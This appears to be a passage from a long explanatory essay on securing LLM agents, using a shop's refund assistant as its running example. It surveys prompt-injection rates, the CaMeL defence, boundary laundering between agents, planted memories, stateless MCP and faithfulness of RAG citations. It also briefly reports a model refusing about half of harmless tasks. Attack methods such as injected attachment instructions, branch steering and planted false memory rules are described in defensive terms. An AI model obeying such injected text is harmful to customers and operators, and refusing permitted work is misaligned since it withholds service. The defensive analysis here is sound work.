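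Other tests found higher rates. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of its runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, so neither age nor size predicts resistance well. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions hidden in email worked 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, while instructions in a group chat worked on every model.

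Some strong models resist injected instructions much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models that had no special protection. GPT-5.5 followed none of the injected instructions and Claude Fable 5 followed 1.5%, although Fable 5 also refused about half of the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1, an older model, followed 36.1%. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and the researchers note that attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model tested that way.

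Even a low rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. Failed attempts may also reveal the attacker, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

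### Designs that limit the damage

If developers can't rely on the model to ignore an instruction, they can design the system so that following it does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action, and describes six ways to approach this.

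| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Lead the model to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any tool's output | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
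| Dual model | A planning model has the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the system has turned it into a request | Distort the request itself |

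Each pattern gives up some flexibility. An action selector can't help with a request that isn't on its list, and a model that plans in advance can't add a step in response to something it reads later. Asking a person to approve every action avoids these restrictions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used fixed workflows, which already provide part of this protection because a programmer sets the steps and injected text can't add one. But a fixed workflow can still carry a false value to the payment step, as the refund assistant's does.

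### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines a planning model and a quarantined model with a record of where every value came from. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
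2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses it.

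The design trusts the user's request. That suits a personal assistant, whose owner has no reason to attack it, but a shop can't trust every customer. The shop would have to write the request itself ("handle this claim under our refund policy") and treat everything the customer sends as data. The program might then be:

```python
claim = read_claim(case)
reason = ask_quarantined_model("Why does she want a refund?", claim)
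order = look_up_order(case)
if reason == "damaged" and order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    pay_refund(order.number, order.price)
else:
    send_to_staff(case)
```

The planning model writes this program without seeing the attachment. The website sets `case` when the logged-in customer selects her order, so she can't specify someone else's. The program contains no call to an email tool, and nothing in the attachment can add one.

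Isolation alone wouldn't protect a program that took the amount from the customer's message. For that, CaMeL needs the labels. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathbf{AG}\left(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\right)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. CaMeL checks rules of this kind when the program is about to call a tool. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check many of them before any tool has run, by turning the program into a diagram of all its possible steps and searching the diagram for a violation. It can therefore reject a program that lacks a required approval and send the planning model an example of the violation.

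In the refund program, the price comes from the order record, so the payment satisfies the rule. But the customer's false report can set `reason` to "damaged" and make the program take the branch that pays. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't introduce new actions, and its policies can restrict the data in permitted actions, but it can't guarantee that the text is true.

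### What the protection costs

The planning model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it can't easily respond to unexpected results. It also needs to know the format of each output in advance, but many tool descriptions leave this out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving every agent its own CaMeL protection lowered task success on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points across five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off the data policies, so the drop comes from separating planning from reading and excludes any further loss from rules that block actions such as payments or emails.

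Policies further reduce the number of tasks a system completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, about half as many as the paper's own system. With the policies off, the two performed about equally. A policy can't distinguish some honest requests from attacks. If a customer's bank has cancelled her card and she sends the details of a new one, the payment rule has to block payment to the new card because the recipient comes from her message. The shop could let staff confirm such cases.

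*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even starker trade-off. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 but let a few attacks through. Both papers promote rival systems, and the SecureClaw comparison ran CaMeL through an adapter, so a carefully tuned version might do better. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. This extra token use is easier to accept than the drop in completed tasks.

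All these results come from benchmarks rather than products with real customers. They suggest that CaMeL suits narrow tasks with predictable steps, such as refunds, better than open-ended ones.

### Protected agents that are unsafe together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that joining several CaMeL agents can undo the protection each one has. In their example, an orchestrator asks one agent for data about job applicants and asks another to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the sending agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user and also sent the data to an outsider.

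Each agent had worked as designed, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one to another. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove, under mild assumptions, that it can happen in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if even one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy resembles the parameterised query. A request from one agent to another has separate fields for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model can refer to the data by name but can't read it. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate fields. On AssetOpsBench, the separate fields lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

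### Misleading tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are a weak point in this design, because the planning model has to read them before it can write a program. CaMeL treats them as trusted, even though a stranger may have written them. If the courier's tool description states that tracking a parcel requires the customer's phone number and home address, the planning model may write a program that sends both, even when the parcel data contains no injected text.

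Such a description needn't be malicious, since many of the mismatches Shi and colleagues found had innocent causes. The shop can reduce the risk by writing its own descriptions of the tools it has approved, or by blocking a changed description until someone reviews it. CaMeL's labels also help, because a policy can use them to block an address from being sent to a courier that isn't allowed to read it. But the shop can't check what the courier's code does with data it was allowed to receive, so it depends on limiting the courier's access in the first place, for example with a token that covers only shipment records.

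### Borrowed authority at Binance

An attacker may not need to inject anything if an AI tool already has too much access. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, and North Korea denied it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes Binance's own report in detail. The attackers took over one engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used an internal AI tool from that computer to compromise two colleagues' computers. One of those two computers held a credential for deploying software, which the attackers used nine days later to launch the theft.

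Binance's statement, quoted in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. It doesn't mention injected text, so the theft isn't a confirmed case of prompt injection. The theft is better evidence of a confused deputy, since the attackers apparently used the tool to reach machines they didn't yet control. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says that only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new, and that the other steps, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, needed no AI.

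Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. If the first engineer had no right to control colleagues' computers, a tool that followed this rule couldn't have controlled them on the engineer's behalf.

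### When a boundary is real

A developer can test the boundary between two components by supposing that an attacker chooses everything the first one sends, then working out the worst that could follow. The answer can differ between systems that look the same on a diagram, as two boxes joined by an arrow. If the quarantined model can return only "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "unclear", the worst result is that it returns the wrong one of the four. When an agent sends free text to another that can make payments and send email, the attacker could at worst cause any payment or email the second agent can send.

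A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that text from one component can't take control of another. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack succeeded against either GPT-5.5 without protection or the CaMeL agents with separate fields. The GPT-5.5 result shows only how the model responded to those attacks, but the CaMeL result follows from what the interpreter allows, so it should hold for new attacks as long as the interpreter has no faults.

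Ordinary code can have faults too. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a software gate that checked the destination of an agent's actions by reading fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The benchmark's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", which weren't on the gate's list of field names. In a separate banking test, the gate let through three of 576 attacks, and all three were password changes.

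By this standard, the refund assistant has a real boundary around the amount and destination of a payment if code takes both from the order record, but not around the reason for the refund, because only a model reads the evidence. The shop might accept that risk for a £38 kettle and ask customers to return anything more expensive before it pays.

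## What does a deployed system remember between calls?

Since a bare language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, a product remembers only what the software around the model saves and puts into a later context:

$$x_t = g(u_t, m_t), \qquad y_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = h(m_t, u_t, y_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message, $m_t$ is the saved state (which a bare call lacks), and $g$ builds the context $x_t$ from the two. The model produces the output $y_t$ without changing its weights $\theta$ (the numbers set in training), and $h$ updates the saved state. The model can therefore stay as fixed as Drexler wanted while the system around it changes with every request.

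### Where the state is

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* points out that people use "memory" for several different things, including conversation history, a file of instructions and a store that several agents share. Who controls the state depends on where it is:

| Place | Who can read it | Who can change or erase it | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resent conversation | The developer, and the model's provider during the call | The developer | Shapes the rest of that conversation |
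| Provider's conversation store | The provider and the developer | The developer through the provider's interface, and the provider under its own rules | Shapes the rest of that conversation |
| Memory files or database | Anyone the operator allows, often including the model | Anyone with write access, often including the model | Can shape every later conversation that reads it |
| Cache | Usually only whoever runs it | Usually nobody directly, but entries expire | Saves time and money, but a cached copy may be out of date |
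| A tool's own records | The tool's operator and authorised users | The tool's operator | Changes what the tool returns next time |
| Logs, and training on them | The operator or provider | They can delete a log, but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model | None until someone uses the logs to train a model or change the system |

A provider may cache its intermediate calculations for the start of a context and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. This should affect only speed and price. But an application can also cache a server's list of tools, and the model may then use outdated tool descriptions until the cache expires.

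In the refund assistant, the drafting model's second call includes everything from the first because the orchestrator resends it. When the case closes, the orchestrator can discard that text. The order record keeps one new fact, that the shop has refunded £38. If the customer writes again tomorrow, the order lookup supplies this fact, which blocks a second refund without the model needing the first conversation. If a member of staff had promised a free replacement lid and the chat held the only record of it, discarding the text would lose the promise.

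The shop can delete its own copy of the conversation, but the model's provider may keep a log and the payment company will keep a record of the transfer. "Stateless" describes a single component or connection, so the shop still has to check what the others keep.

### How MCP removed its sessions

The July 2026 revision of MCP made the connection between an application and a tool server stateless. Under the previous version, the application first exchanged messages with the server to agree on a protocol version and features. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the application had to attach to every later request. Without the technical wrapping, a request to the courier's tracking tool might have looked like this:

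```text
Session: 7f20c6
Tool: track_parcel
Tracking number: PX4471
```

The new request carries what the server would otherwise have had to look up:

```text
Protocol version: 2026-07-28
Application: refund-assistant 1.0
Tool: track_parcel
Tracking number: PX4471
```

Busy services run many copies of the same server. A session tied the application to the copy that issued the identifier, unless all copies shared a session store. Any copy can answer the new request.

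Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, argued that sessions had also failed as a place to keep data because applications started and ended them at different points. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one open from launch until they closed, and web applications typically opened one per page load. Suppose the courier's server kept a half-finished claim for a lost parcel in the session. The claim would be lost before the next call in ChatGPT, while two conversations in a desktop application could edit the same claim. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same hazard, in which instructions from one conversation influence another through a shared server.

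A server that needs to keep information between calls can now issue a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls. The courier might offer a tool called `open_claim` that returns `clm_q8v2z`, which the model then includes when it adds a photograph or submits the claim. The protocol treats the handle like any other text.

Handles also let agents share some state and keep the rest separate. In one of Alexander's examples, several subagents research products for a single order. They need a shared shopping basket but separate browsers. In a shared session they interfere with one another's browsing, and in separate sessions they fill different baskets. With handles, the lead agent can give them all the same basket identifier while each opens its own browser.

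### What became easier to inspect

A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post describes the result as a stateless protocol with stateful applications. Alexander reports that in an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, 90.0% did not use the session identifier and only 2.5% stored application data under it. The revision therefore removed very little memory. Servers that run as a single program on the user's computer can also keep data while the program runs, although the proposal advises against relying on this.

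The revision did make three things easier to see. Tool calls now include a handle, so a reader of the record can tell which calls concerned the same claim. A server's tool list can no longer change as a side effect of another request, whereas previously a database server could reveal new tools once the model had connected to a database. And a server can ask the user a question only while it is handling a request, so each question can be traced to a request.

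The contents of the claim stay on the courier's server and can't be read from the handle. Alexander recommends handles with no readable meaning, because a model might guess the pattern of a readable one. The protocol also doesn't mark a piece of text as a handle, so software can't automatically list all the state an agent has created. The courier can even keep a history of everything the shop's account has requested without issuing a handle.

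Visible handles have their own risks because they end up in chat logs and in messages to other agents. Alexander advises that servers check on every call that the user has the right to use the handle they present. Sessions needed the same check, and one of MCP's official software development kits had omitted it. A handle can also disappear when software shortens a long conversation, and then nobody can use it to find what it refers to.

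### Assistants that remember

Products for the public have moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI can now store a conversation for developers, so a program can send a new message with a reference to the earlier text instead of resending that text. The model still receives the earlier text, but the developer can no longer see all of it in the request.

When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it mostly saved details that users asked it to remember. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which uses past chats to build and revise a picture of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new version, launched in June 2026, that can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore" after the trip.

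According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary, and ChatGPT may list the sources behind a personalised answer, but both the summary and the list may be incomplete.

Erasing a detail can mean deleting it from several places. Suppose the customer told ChatGPT about the burn from her kettle and it saved the detail. Deleting the chat may leave the saved memory, and deleting the memory leaves the chat, so she has to delete both, along with any file or connected email that contains the information. Choosing "Don't mention this again" deletes none of these. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If she has a personal account, OpenAI may also use her chats and remembered information to improve its models unless she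 has turned that setting off. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts.

She could avoid most of this with a temporary chat, which creates no memories and can start without the existing ones. But OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even in a temporary chat or with memory turned off.

Developers who build their own agents can get tighter control over memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stored as files, with separate permissions for reading and writing. A log records which agent and session produced each memory, and developers can restore an earlier version or remove content from the history. This is close to the checkpoint and restart that Drexler proposed. It comes much closer than ChatGPT's memory to passing the test of controlled retention, although developers have to use the controls.

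### Agents that keep working

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that continue working between conversations. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and extended them to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer, starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work. The Japanese version of the launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot can work around the clock and connect to more than 4,000 apps.

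A dot could easily become one of the shop's customers. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. To do this, the dot has to remember the purchase and keep track of the price for several weeks, and the shop's own assistant can do neither.

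OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes other limits on dots: a separate computer for each dot, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. Users can also pause a dot, but it keeps whatever it has learned, so pausing it does less than resetting a component to a known starting state.

A dot departs further from Drexler's fixed, tested components than a chatbot with a few saved preferences does. Its model may stay fixed for months, but its instructions, files and connected accounts also affect what it does, and these can change every day.

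### Does memory improve results?

OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer memory systems work better than older ones. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
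| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The largest gain is in staying accurate over time, but even the 2026 system failed about a quarter of that test. The scores measure how well ChatGPT uses memory when memory is relevant, but they don't show how often it brings up an old detail that makes an answer worse.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examined agents doing longer tasks. A Korean summary of it, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 answered 25 questions about a company's documents. With search alone, its answers met 53% of the grading criteria. With search and a wiki (a set of linked notes organised by subject), they met 61%. With only 25 questions, this difference is at most weak evidence that the wiki helps. The wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually contained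 the answer, and building and maintaining it took extra computing.

More notes don't necessarily help. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Anthropic had two models play the video game Pokémon Red, in which players progress by winning badges. One model kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The models may also have differed in skill, so the result doesn't show that the extra files caused the poor play.

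### Stale and false memories

An agent with memory can also do worse than one without it. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports an experiment that tested agents after the facts had changed. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while one that only added to its memory scored 0.21. An agent that replaced old entries with new ones also scored 0.21, so overwriting didn't fix the problem in that test. The experiment reversed the facts completely, which makes old memories as misleading as possible. An agent whose facts rarely change would lose much less.

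A stale memory may cause no visible error. Illingworth had told his AI research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Later, much of the best material in his field began to appear as preprints and company reports, and the tool left it out for months. He noticed only because colleagues kept sending him papers the tool should have found.

False memories can begin as reasonable guesses. The Korean summary reports that unverified guesses hindered agents' later work in Anthropic's experiments. The shop could have the same problem with the courier that marks parcels as delivered when they reach a collection point. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund because of that status, it might save the note "this courier's delivery status is reliable". When another customer's lamp is left at the collection point, the status will be misleading again, and the note will seem to confirm it.

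### Planted memories

An attacker can also plant a false memory. Suppose a customer's attachment contains an instruction to record that damage claims no longer need evidence. If the assistant saves this false rule in notes shared across all its conversations, the rule can affect other customers' cases long after the attachment is gone.

Persistence greatly changes the arithmetic of prompt injection. Suppose the attacker sends $N$ messages, and each independently has a probability $q$ of succeeding. Without memory, the expected number of affected requests is $qN$. If the first success leaves a note that the model then always follows, the expected number is

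$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q)^k\right] = N - \frac{(1-q)\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]}{q}$$

With $q = 0.5\%$ and 200 messages, that is about 74 affected requests instead of one. This figure may be too high, because a real model wouldn't follow the note every time and staff might find it. But it also leaves out the honest customers whose cases the note would affect.

Saving text can also defeat protections such as CaMeL, which label values that come from untrusted sources. If the shop stores the note without its label, the note looks like the shop's own information the next day. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same fault, boundary laundering, in text passed between agents rather than from one day to the next. The shop could store the label with the note, and keep each customer's notes separate so that a note planted by one customer can affect only that customer's case.

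### The same request can produce a different answer

Removing memory doesn't make a model's answers repeatable. The software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives. If the drafting model has a 90% chance of approving a certain refund and a 10% chance of refusing it, ten identical requests will all get the same decision only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} + 0.1^{10}$).

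A developer can tell the software always to take the most probable token, but small differences may remain. Providers process requests from many customers in the same batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one is ranked higher, and every later token depends on that choice. The shop's answer can therefore vary with how busy the provider is, even though nothing from other customers' requests enters its context.

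The provider may also update the model behind a name without telling the shop, or change the software that runs it. Asking for a fixed version reduces this risk until the provider retires that version. If an accountant asks why the shop refunded the kettle, the shop needs the answer it saved at the time, because running the request again could still produce a different one.

### What a reset leaves behind

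Restarting a component doesn't undo what it has done. If the refund assistant pays £38 and then loses all its data, the customer still has the money. If the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, a stateless orchestrator that simply tries again will pay twice.

The usual protection is to make the payment idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. The shop gives each refund its own identifier, and the payment tool does not pay the same one twice. This works only because the payment tool keeps a record. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) notes that the new protocol shifts retries and idempotency to other layers. David Crowder, a consultant quoted in Wagner's *MCP Went Stateless* (2026), warns that companies underestimate the work of finding where their systems relied on the old assumptions.

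An agent with enough access can also leave information for its later self outside its official memory, by saving a document, sending an email or adding a calendar entry. If the user erases a dot's memory but leaves those accounts connected, the dot may read the information again the next morning. A restart therefore discards what a component has picked up, as Drexler argues, only if the operator also resets or disconnects everything the component can both write to and read from. That is manageable for the shop's drafting model, which can only write drafts and look up orders, but much harder for an agent connected to someone's email, files and calendar.

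### How much continuity is worth having?

People have good reasons to want memory. A customer with an unresolved claim shouldn't have to explain the burn to her hand three times, and a personal agent that lost its record of the user's projects every night would be nearly useless. Repeating information also takes time and tokens.

Memory makes testing harder, though. If the shop's assistant could have any combination of 20 independent notes about a customer, each request could start from any of $2^{20}$, or about a million, states. The shop could test the empty state thoroughly and still miss the combination that causes a wrong refund. Bronsdon cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or giving it up.

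Limiting where a memory applies avoids part of this trade-off. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, according to an announcement quoted by Willison, so information from one client's work stays out of another's. ChatGPT offers a similar setting. A company can also let many agents read a shared store but only a few write to it.

The refund assistant needs very little memory of this kind, and the shop doesn't need to let the model write its own notes about who deserves a refund. Ordinary code can record the refund, the date and any promise staff have approved. The orchestrator keeps the conversation until the case closes, then deletes it. If customers have to keep asking for replies in Welsh, the shop can add a field for preferred language.

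## Can retrieval show where an answer came from?

The refund assistant doesn't need to remember the shop's policy either, because its retriever looks the policy up for each request. If the shop saves the passages that the drafting model received, it can check later whether they included the 30-day limit for damaged goods. But it can't tell whether the model got the limit from them. Many shops have similar rules, so the model may have learned the 30-day figure in training and cited the policy afterwards.

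### From documents to a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation got its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). In most systems today, software compares the question's vector with each passage's vector and adds the closest few passages to the model's context. To allow citations, the software also stores each passage's source and date, and it numbers the passages it adds. The model then marks its statements with those numbers.

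The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of the question's vector $q$ and the passage's vector $d$:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the customer's message about the cracked kettle became $(4, 3)$, which has length 5. The passages below also have vectors of length 5.

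| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days of delivery | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 |
| Refunds go to the original card | (5, 0) | (20 + 0) / 25 = 0.80 |
| The warehouse closes on public holidays | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0 |

A retriever that returns two passages would pick the two about refunds. A high score means only that two texts are about similar things, so a policy the shop withdrew last year could score as high as the current one.

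Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their system considered each passage separately and then combined the results. In one version, the probability of the next token $y_i$ was

$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is one of the retrieved passages and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. This let the researchers calculate how much each passage had contributed to each word. When the system wrote about Ernest Hemingway, a passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had a large influence on the word "Sun". The passages' influence then evened out, and the language model could finish the title without any passage. Even a single book title could therefore come partly from a document and partly from the model's weights. Most systems now put all the passages into one context, which lets the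 model compare them but doesn't produce these separate contributions.

In agentic search, the model writes the queries itself, reads the results and decides whether to search again. If the damaged-goods policy refers to separate rules for electrical items, the model can search for those rules next. A single search on the customer's message might miss them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares ordinary RAG with Search-R1, a model trained to search this way, on five sets of questions that require linking several facts. Search-R1 scored between 2.8 and 6.7 percentage points higher.

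### What the shop can inspect

A document collection is ordinary text, so staff can read it, correct it and decide who may see each part, whereas nobody can find the sentence that contains the refund limit in a model's weights.

| What staff can inspect | What they can find out | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The collection | Whether the shop has a policy on damaged goods, and its wording | Someone approves what goes in |
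| Access rights | Whether a customer's request could draw on notes meant for staff | Software removes forbidden passages before the model receives them |
| The passages returned | What the model had in front of it | The orchestrator saves them |
| Dates and versions | Whether the policy was in force on the day of the decision | The shop keeps old versions |

Staff can also change a system's answers without retraining the model, by replacing the documents it searches. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. Their system named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly when it used Wikipedia from 2016, and 68% of the 2018 office-holders when it used Wikipedia from 2018. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Overall, the answers clearly depended on the documents, but this doesn't prove where any one answer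 came from. On another set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. It may have memorized those answers during training or inferred them from clues.

Agentic search lets staff inspect the queries as well as the results. But if the model searches the open web, a page may change before anyone checks it, so the shop has to save a copy.

### What a search can miss

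A list of retrieved passages doesn't show what the search failed to find. The retriever might return the general policy on damaged goods but miss an exception for kettles. The model's answer would then have an accurate citation and still be wrong.

Some failures are unavoidable if each text has only one vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of $n$ documents in which every possible set of $k$ documents should be the top result for some question. If the documents in each set must outscore all others by at least $2\gamma$, the vectors need at least

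$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

numbers each. The proof works by packing points into a space. Two questions that need different sets of documents must have vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only so many vectors that far apart. With a million documents, sets of 1,000 and a gap of 0.2, each vector needs at least 3,296 numbers. Web-scale search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000.

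The shop is far from this limit. If it had 200 policy passages and every question needed two of them, the formula would require only five numbers per vector. But in practice, retrievers fail well before the theoretical limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of fictional people's likes and asked 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading vector models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results.

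The vector models also failed on a version with only 46 documents, although the researchers could solve it with 12 numbers per vector when they set the numbers directly. The theorem therefore doesn't explain most of these failures, which must also come from how the models learn to represent text.

BM25, an older method that matches keywords, scored almost perfectly on the full test. When the researchers replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, its score fell by about 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read all 46 documents at once. Similarly, the shop could put its whole refund policy in the model's context if the policy is short enough. This would remove the risk that the search misses an exception, but the shop would learn less about which passage mattered.

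### Correct, supported and faithful

An answer is correct if it is true, and a citation supports a statement if the cited document backs it up. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. If the model answers from its weights and then looks for a passage to cite, the paper calls this post-rationalization.

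In one example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin". One retrieved passage states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises its nightlife. A model that could answer without the passages might cite either one. A reader can see that a citation to the nightlife passage is wrong, but can't tell from a citation to the other passage whether the model used it.

For the refund assistant, the three properties can come apart like this:

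| What happened | Correct answer? | Supporting citation? | Faithful citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads "30 days" in the current policy and cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model recalls 30 days as a common rule and cites the current policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model reads "14 days" in a withdrawn policy and cites that | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model reads "30 days" but cites the passage about original cards | Yes | No | No |

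Mistakes add up across the stages. Suppose the system finds the right policy 90% of the time, follows it 95% of the time and cites it correctly 90% of the time. If errors at each stage are independent, about 77% of answers ($0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.90$) get all three right. That share would be 90% if the errors all fell on the same difficult requests, and 75% if no two errors ever coincided. If the shop ignored the citations, it would probably find more than 77% of the answers correct, because a model sometimes gives the right answer without the right passage.

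### Errors in legal research and news

Lawyers need to know where a statement came from, and legal database companies were early to advertise RAG as a cure for invented cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested three of their products in the spring of 2024 with just over 200 legal questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than all three.

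Most of the errors came from misreading real documents. For example, Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching cars as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it. The link worked, so a lawyer would have had to read the case to discover the mistake.

Westlaw sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. The researchers suspected that the product added citations in a second pass and left out cases marked as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep bad sources out of the citations also hid which statements most needed checking.

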